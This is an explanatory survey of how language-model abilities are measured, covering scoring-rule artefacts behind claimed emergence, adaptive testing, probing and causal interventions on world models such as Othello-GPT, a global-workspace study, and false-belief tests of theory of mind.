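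Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, so a smaller model's failure is little evidence of what a larger one will do. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the design change they had suggested.

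### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could produce these jumps. Suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the rule gives credit only when every token is right, the expected score is *pᴸ*. If the rule counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

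| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on a ten-token answer, the all-or-nothing score rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who saw only that score might think the larger model had acquired a new ability, although its average error count had only fallen from two tokens per answer to one in every two answers. The formula treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it still gave curves much like the published ones.

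In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the choice of scoring method could explain sudden jumps in ability. They used GPT-3 models doing four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also kept the strict rule but generated more test problems so they could detect lower accuracy, and found that even the smallest models got a few answers right.

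More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced the appearance of an emergent ability in networks that were gradually getting better at classifying images, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

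Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, and found that even among small models scoring near chance, the larger ones gave correct answers higher probabilities. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear in multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by rescoring such tests for LaMDA, another Google model family. The jumps disappeared when they scored the models' probabilities instead of their choices.

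The strict rule is still valid alongside the gentler one. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so the jump from 11% to 60% matters to anyone who wants to use the model. But the jump isn't evidence that the model started working in a new way. Schaeffer and colleagues said that some emergent abilities might be real.

One of the supporting arguments in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* is weaker. The paper reported that at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules ever showed emergence, using a formula that divides a model family's total gain by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, points out that this formula can miss a sharp jump. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score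 is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step would ordinarily be considered a jump.

### Counting rare successes

Adding test problems is an inefficient way to detect a very low success rate. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 999 times in 1,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced PassUntil, a method that gives a model the same question repeatedly until it passes, with a limit of 100,000 attempts. If the model passes *r* times in *K* attempts, its estimated success rate is *r*/*K*.

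They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in the small ones, where an ordinary test would have shown only zeros. The rates rose steadily with size, roughly following

success rate = exp(−*cN*^(−α)),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants fitted to the data. Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to the smaller models and used it to predict how the largest would do.

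| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Writing programs, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first prediction, which was off by only 0.05%. The last, for naming films from emoji, was 19% too high, and that is the only one of the three tests that other researchers had commonly cited as emergent. The estimated pass rates are also rough, because Hu and colleagues stopped testing each question after one or two passes. If a model's true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester always stops at the first pass, the estimates will average more than ten times the true rate, because an occasional early pass produces a very high estimate.

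Even with this finer measurement, some abilities improved faster than the curve predicted. On five of eight tests that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, performance rose smoothly but at an increasing rate, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues derived from a common explanation for emergence, in which a task needs many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. They showed that if each step follows the curve above, the whole task should improve more and more slowly relative to it. They suggest that larger models may switch to a better method of solving the task. A curve based on this idea fits their data, but they say they have not shown that the models contain two such methods.

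### Jumps that survive

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing gets a four-option question right within a few tries. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their scores on such tests with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved as soon as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The threshold remained when they rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Once the loss was below 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

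The bend may reflect learning how to take a multiple-choice test more than knowledge of the 57 subjects. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, randomly reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. Some scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. The others scored 25% or more. A larger model retrained on the same mixture always learned the format.

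Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in small networks that learned to add. They trained hundreds of networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. Networks of the same size often either handled the longer sums or failed badly, depending on their random starting weights, and a continuous measure of error still showed two groups. The proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually with network size. Most studies of emergence train only one model of each size, so they could easily mistake a lucky run for evidence that an ability appears at that size.

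Researchers saw the clearest sudden change when they followed single models through training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. A scoring threshold can't explain this rise, because the study measured the probability directly. However, the study mostly tested one prompt per task, and a jump during training is different from a jump between sizes. Larger models learned to continue the sequence earlier on average, and in the smallest sizes some runs never learned it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,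 concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all.

### Asking a model about a sentence

The retrained copies that scored near 0% on MMLU might still have favoured some of the right answers, but a test that required a particular format could not show it. Grammar tests raise the same problem. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The sentences form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature under test, so length or subject matter cannot explain the model's preference.

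Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models questions with reading the probabilities they assign to text. They tested six models on grammar, the prediction of the last word of a sentence, and plausibility, such as whether an archer releases an arrow or an interview, using three wordings for the questions. To include text the models had not seen in training, they took 222 items from news articles that appeared after the models' training data ended. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with its probabilities. Models also did worse when they had to judge one sentence at a time than when the researchers compared a pair.

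The choice of measurement matters in a dispute about what language models know. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences containing rare constructions, and concluded from its answers that it had a "critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". Jennifer Hu and others later used materials from that study to make minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences in each pair, and reported that the models had knowledge the questions had not revealed.

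A defender of Dentella can say that ordinary speakers can answer such questions, so a system that can't lacks something they have. Speakers can also reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one next to it. Probabilities alone don't provide such a verdict, because a long grammatical sentence about something unusual can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. A defender of probabilities can answer that children speak grammatically for years before they can explain the rules, and nobody concludes that they don't know them. The disagreement is partly about whether knowing a language includes judging sentences on request. Hu and Levy avoid this question by concluding only that a model's failure to answer correctly doesn't prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge, and that claim is hard to dispute.

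Researchers can't always compare a model's answers with the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users of one of its GPT-3.5 models look up the probability of any token they chose. Outsiders mostly have to study models like that by asking them questions.

### What small models can't show

If auxiliary task demands hide abilities, they should hide more in weaker systems, as they seem to in younger children. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this prediction in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking a model directly with reading the probabilities it assigns. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between given answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and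 the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer.

In all four areas, models did worse under the more demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. This may be a sign of hidden ability, since a model with no relevant ability might be expected to fail equally under both methods, but guessing may explain part of the reasoning result. A model without the relevant ability can pick the right price from two options half the time but will almost never write it unaided, so guessing alone would produce a gap. The grammar result is more convincing evidence of hidden ability because guessing gives 50% under both methods. Hu and Frank also asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "1" scores 50% too.

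Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. A good student can fail an exam because of nerves. Language models presumably do not get nervous, but the grammar tests show that their failures can also have causes other than a lack of competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Critics may demand nearly perfect scores before crediting a model with human grammar, but dismiss people's mistakes as slips. The remedy is to test people under the same conditions and count their mistakes.

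It is just as easy to overestimate a machine's cognition. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell uses photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, but the monkey's expression signals terror and the robot is running a program. A fluent answer from a language model can mislead in the same way.

Another objection to crediting models with hidden abilities is practical. Someone who wants a model to correct an essay gains little from learning that it assigns low probabilities to the mistakes if it leaves them in when asked to fix them. The demanding test is the right one for this purpose, but the probabilities are better evidence for a scientist who wants to know whether a system can learn grammar from text alone. Hidden abilities may also be useful for forecasting. Hu and Frank's gap shrinks as models get larger,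 so an ability that a small model shows only in its probabilities may appear in a larger model's answers.

Special elicitation methods also need a control. A researcher who gives a language model two sentences, one of them correct, has done part of the model's task. She can check how much by applying the same method to a simple program that uses only how often words occur next to each other. If the program scores as well as the language model, the method has revealed nothing about grammar.

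### Items that are too easy or too hard

Scores also depend on which questions a test contains. Item response theory, which psychologists use to design examinations, describes each item by its difficulty *b* and by a number *a* for how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker with ability θ answers correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. The information an item gives about θ is

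*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

which is greatest at that point. If a model almost always passes an item or almost always fails it, the result is nearly certain in advance and reveals little. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information), so a researcher can work out how many items she needs. With *a* = 1 and a target standard error of 0.2:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Chance of passing if the item is too easy | Information per item | Items needed |
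|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

An item four units too easy or too hard gives about one-fourteenth as much information as a well-matched one. A fixed benchmark can therefore barely distinguish between models once most of them score close to 0% or 100%. If its items are all about equally difficult, it can also produce another apparent jump, because a model family whose ability rises steadily will score near zero for a while, rise sharply, and then level off near 100%.

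An adaptive test avoids much of this waste by choosing different items for different models. Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first use the answers of earlier models to estimate *a* and *b* for every item. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the new model's ability.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
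3. Raise the estimate after a right answer, lower it after a wrong one, and choose the next item.

An adaptive test can need far fewer items than a fixed one. For a model with ability 3, a fixed test of 100 items with *a* = 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 provides total information of about 9.1. An adaptive test could provide as much with 37 items well matched to the model's ability. In practice it would need a few more, because it has to estimate that ability first. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same procedure for tests of model safety.

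The formula is less suited to multiple-choice questions. It predicts that a very weak model will almost never be right, but with four options the model can guess correctly a quarter of the time. Guessing reduces the information from an item two units too hard to about a quarter of the value in the table. Adaptive testing also cannot make up for a shortage of difficult questions. If the hardest item has difficulty 4 and a new model has ability 8, every item is at least four units too easy, and test designers have to write harder ones.

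Psychologists call *a* the item's "discrimination". A high value means that models with a high θ pass the item much more often than models with a low θ, not that the item separates rival explanations. If the strong models owe their success to a shortcut, the items on which the shortcut works best may have the highest values of *a*, and an adaptive test will tend to select them. A leaked item also distorts the estimate of θ more in a short test. A model that has memorised one hard answer gets a higher estimate and then harder questions. Unless those have leaked too, it will probably fail them, which brings the estimate back down.

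## 2022–2026: tests that look inside the model

An adaptive test can measure a model's ability precisely, but it relies only on the model's answers. Block's lookup machine could give the same answers as a thinking person. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that behaviour supports only limited conclusions about intelligence, and that researchers should study the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Mechanisms are easier to study in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can alter any of the model's activations and run the same input again.

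Much of this research tests the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict sequences builds a world model, an internal model of whatever produced those sequences. The rival explanation is that it learns many statistical regularities that usually give the right answer.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To look for parts of speech, a researcher records the activations for each word in many sentences and trains the probe to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain enough information to work out the answer. But a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. If the activations identify the word *cat*, the probe can memorise that *cat* is a noun, even if the model doesn't represent nouns.

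Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorise. They gave every word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. Since they had invented the tags, a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

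| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, while a network probe can combine them in more complicated ways. All three probes did equally well on the real task. But the largest one learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

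The control task has its own problems. In real English *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best way to do the control task is therefore pure memorising, unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probing method that learned the random tags with 74% accuracy. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's score, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

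Other controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

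### Othello-GPT

In 2022 researchers applied probes to a model trained on the board game Othello, whose rules and positions they knew completely. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal.

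In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The model was given no rules and no board, and each of the 60 playable squares was represented only by a token. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

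They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but network probes got the error down to 1.7%. Hewitt and Liang's work is a reason to be suspicious of this result, because a network probe might reconstruct the board from the moves by itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so most of the improvement must have come from what the model had learned.

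A model may also contain information that it never uses. Li and colleagues checked for this with a causal intervention, which means changing a model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts:

1. They gave the model part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. They chose one square, for example one with a white disc.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read that disc as black.
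4. They let the model continue its computation, repeating the adjustment at each later layer.
5. They compared the moves it now predicted with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the altered board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In a second set of 1,000 cases, they changed the board to one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors.

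These results are much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. The researchers adjusted the activations to change the probe's reading, so the predicted moves didn't have to change with it. The model also couldn't have learned which moves usually follow on an impossible board, because its training data contained no such boards. Researchers later used similar methods to test whether models track beliefs internally.

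### "Mine" and "yours"

When their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model had no simple code for the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found one by training linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), instead of black from white.

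| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, so it can't reverse its reading every turn, but a network probe can. The first linear probes failed because they relied on the auxiliary assumption that the model would represent discs by colour, as people do.

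The simpler code also allowed a simpler intervention:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the model's activations at one layer, *d* is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is how far *x* is moved along *d*. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method, and removing a disc left an average of 0.02.

The represented board does not explain everything the model does. From about the thirtieth move, the model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the full board. By then most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. But changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.11 errors on average. The model may therefore use both the board and a shortcut, and a test that can detect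 only one of them would miss this.

### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be easy without any knowledge of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

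Vafa and colleagues based a better test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of formal languages. The theorem applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states are really different, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be many moves long. They derived two requirements from this. Here, *L*(*s*) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after a history *s*, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%.

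- **Compression:** if histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same state, then *L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂).
- **Distinction:** if they lead to different states, the model should accept after *s*₁, and reject after *s*₂, the shortest continuations that are legal only in the first case.

To test this, they trained models on routes between intersections in Manhattan, based on taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random wanderings. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

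| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same onward routes after either one. The models trained on shortest routes seldom did. A probe could identify the current intersection from these models' activations over 90% of the time, so the models had information about their location but did not use it consistently.

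However, the compression score is strict. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one history, and failed the pair if the model rejected any step of them after the other history. If each continuation has 30 turns, the model must be consistent on 900 turns to pass. A model that is inconsistent on one turn in 1,300, independently each time, would pass only half the pairs. The third model's 50% could therefore reflect rare mistakes, and it scored 100% when the test looked only one turn ahead. All-or-nothing scoring can similarly make gradual improvement look like a jump.

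Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third model's routes implied. Their program added a new street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map contained streets that set off northwest but led east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers above others. They then drew a second map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's own error rate, and it was much closer to the real Manhattan. Random errors alone therefore don't explain the strange streets, and the model's errors must follow some pattern.

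In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 10% of turns, the models trained on shortest routes nearly always failed. These models had never seen a driver leave the best route, but a driver with a map would have coped. The model trained on random wanderings coped until detours were very frequent. It still completed 74% of routes when 75% of turns were replaced, even though its map was incoherent in places.

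Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Li's two Othello models. The one trained on random games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction. The one trained on tournament games scored 0% and 27%, although about 95% of its top choices were legal. This comparison is a little unfair, because the test positions came from random games that experts would not play. An expert's next move can also depend on more than what is legal, and the earlier moves may reveal how strong the players are. Still, when 10% of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, the tournament model finished only 5% of games legally, which is hard to explain if it had learned the rules.

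### Planets and the law of gravity

All these tests examined a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could apply the same knowledge to a new task. They gave a trained model a small amount of data for the new task and observed how it generalised. They call this an inductive-bias probe, although it examines the model's behaviour and not its activations.

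The researchers gave each Othello board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few examples. A model that used the board to learn this new task should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a GPT-style model already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and an identical network without that earlier training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained model was worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.62 against the other network's 0.84. The trained models tended to confuse different positions when the same moves were legal in both.

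This is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a model can use the board to choose moves and still fail to use it for a new task after brief training. Besides the artificial task of predicting random labels, Vafa and colleagues tried natural tasks, such as predicting which colour has more discs. Across five network designs, those that did better on the random labels tended to do better on the natural tasks too.

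Their most striking example was about planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, so it had at least matched Kepler.

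To test whether the model had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict the force. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

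Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Bad force predictions could also explain this, because a formula search on them may well return a different strange formula each time. The comparison was also uneven. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. The main model saw only positions, which may have given it little information about the mass because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit.

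Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the input format. Vafa's model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, with no indication that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the model's learned codes for the bins and found only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could not work out the distances it needed to find the force.

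They therefore trained new models on plain numbers, adding noise to the positions so that the models learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives *R*², which is 1 when a probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

| Positions the model could see | Force | Ellipse |
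|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model that saw 100 positions could fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. With only two positions, a model had to do something closer to Newton's calculation. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it.

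This reply undermines the idea that such networks can't represent the force, but it supports Vafa's broader point that accurate prediction doesn't require representing it. The Keplerian model, which fitted ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, so it would have scored higher on a test of prediction alone. The high score for force is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the equation shows that a linear probe can estimate the acceleration by adding and subtracting two successive positions and a good prediction of the third. Liu and colleagues relied on such probes and did not test whether their models could use the force in a new task.

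### A global workspace

In the tests using Othello, Manhattan and the planets, researchers knew what a correct world model would contain. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, instead took their criteria from a theory of the human mind. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on the global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed.

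Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, and that a small part becomes conscious by entering a shared workspace where many other processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) distinguishes this part in people by their ability to describe it, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning.

To look for something similar in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on the model's later output across many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call the resulting set of representations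 the J-space and report that it has all five properties they tested for. It occupies a band of the model's middle layers.

The model's use of these representations in reasoning is better evidence than its ability to report them. The lens selects representations by their effect on what the model will write, so the model's ability to report them is expected, but the lens does not directly select for their use in reasoning. The theory predicts that changing a representation in the workspace will affect many different tasks, such as describing a concept and drawing an inference from it. It predicts that changing one outside the workspace will disturb only some automatic process, such as keeping a sentence grammatical.

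Even a full set of positive results would leave open whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Block has long distinguished information that is available for reasoning and report from what an experience feels like. The study can provide evidence about what information is available, but a conclusion about experience also requires the assumption that being in a workspace is enough for experience, even in a machine. The theory's critics reject that assumption for brains too.

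Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory, took part in the research before it was published. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. This made the team less likely to misunderstand what the theory requires, but it also means that the researchers had not settled all their tests before seeing results. The test would be stronger if a team fixed its criteria in advance and applied them to another company's model. It could also include a model that the theory predicts will fail.

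## 2023–2026: testing whether models understand false beliefs

Gurnee and colleagues took their criteria for testing Claude from a theory of the brain. Other researchers had already used a test from child psychology to find out whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The term dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

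If a girl knows where her ball is, a child can predict where she will look just by saying where the ball is, without considering what she believes. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the child has a theory of mind. To test for one, psychologists tell stories in which a character believes something false, so that a child who ignores the character's belief will give the wrong answer.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the first false-belief task in 1983, which psychologists now call unexpected transfer. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. John should look for the cat in the basket, but three-year-olds tend to say he will look in the box. In the other common task, unexpected contents, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads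 the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

### Kosinski's forty stories

Both examples come from *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released in February 2023. He gave nine language models 20 stories of each type. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so that the models could not simply recall published ones. Each story also had a reversed version, in which the popcorn and the chocolate, or the box and the basket, changed places. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. He suggested that something like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

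Kosinski also scrambled the words of the stories, and GPT-3.5 then usually failed, so it had not relied only on how often each word appeared. But the character held a false belief in all 40 stories, so a model could have passed by assuming that characters are always wrong.

Kosinski addressed this in a revised version, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), by adding three control stories to each task. In the controls for the cat story, John sees Mark move the cat, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the same place, so John's belief about where the cat is remains true. To solve one task, a model now had to answer 16 questions correctly, two for each of the four stories and two for each story's reversed version. He also corrected some stories after reviewers commented on them.

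| Version of the study | GPT-3 (January 2022) | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 70% | 93% | not tested |
| March 2023 | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 35% | 90% |
| February 2024 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

*PNAS* published the study later in 2024 under a more neutral title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The published version compares GPT-4 to six-year-olds and presents emergence as one possible interpretation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still repeats the first version's 93% figure and its comparison to nine-year-olds.

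Kosinski took GPT-4's smaller fall as a sign that its answers were robust, but the scoring rule, which required a model to pass every story in a task, can explain much of the difference. After he corrected the stories, GPT-3.5 solved 60% of the tasks without the controls and 20% with them. The controls increased each task from one pair of stories to four. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each pair would pass all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so GPT-3.5 may have been about as good at the controls as at the original stories. By the same calculation, a model that started at 95% would fall to 81%, and GPT-4 fell to 75%. Separate scores for the control stories would be more informative than the combined score. Still, with the controls, a model that always assumed the character was wrong would have solved no tasks.

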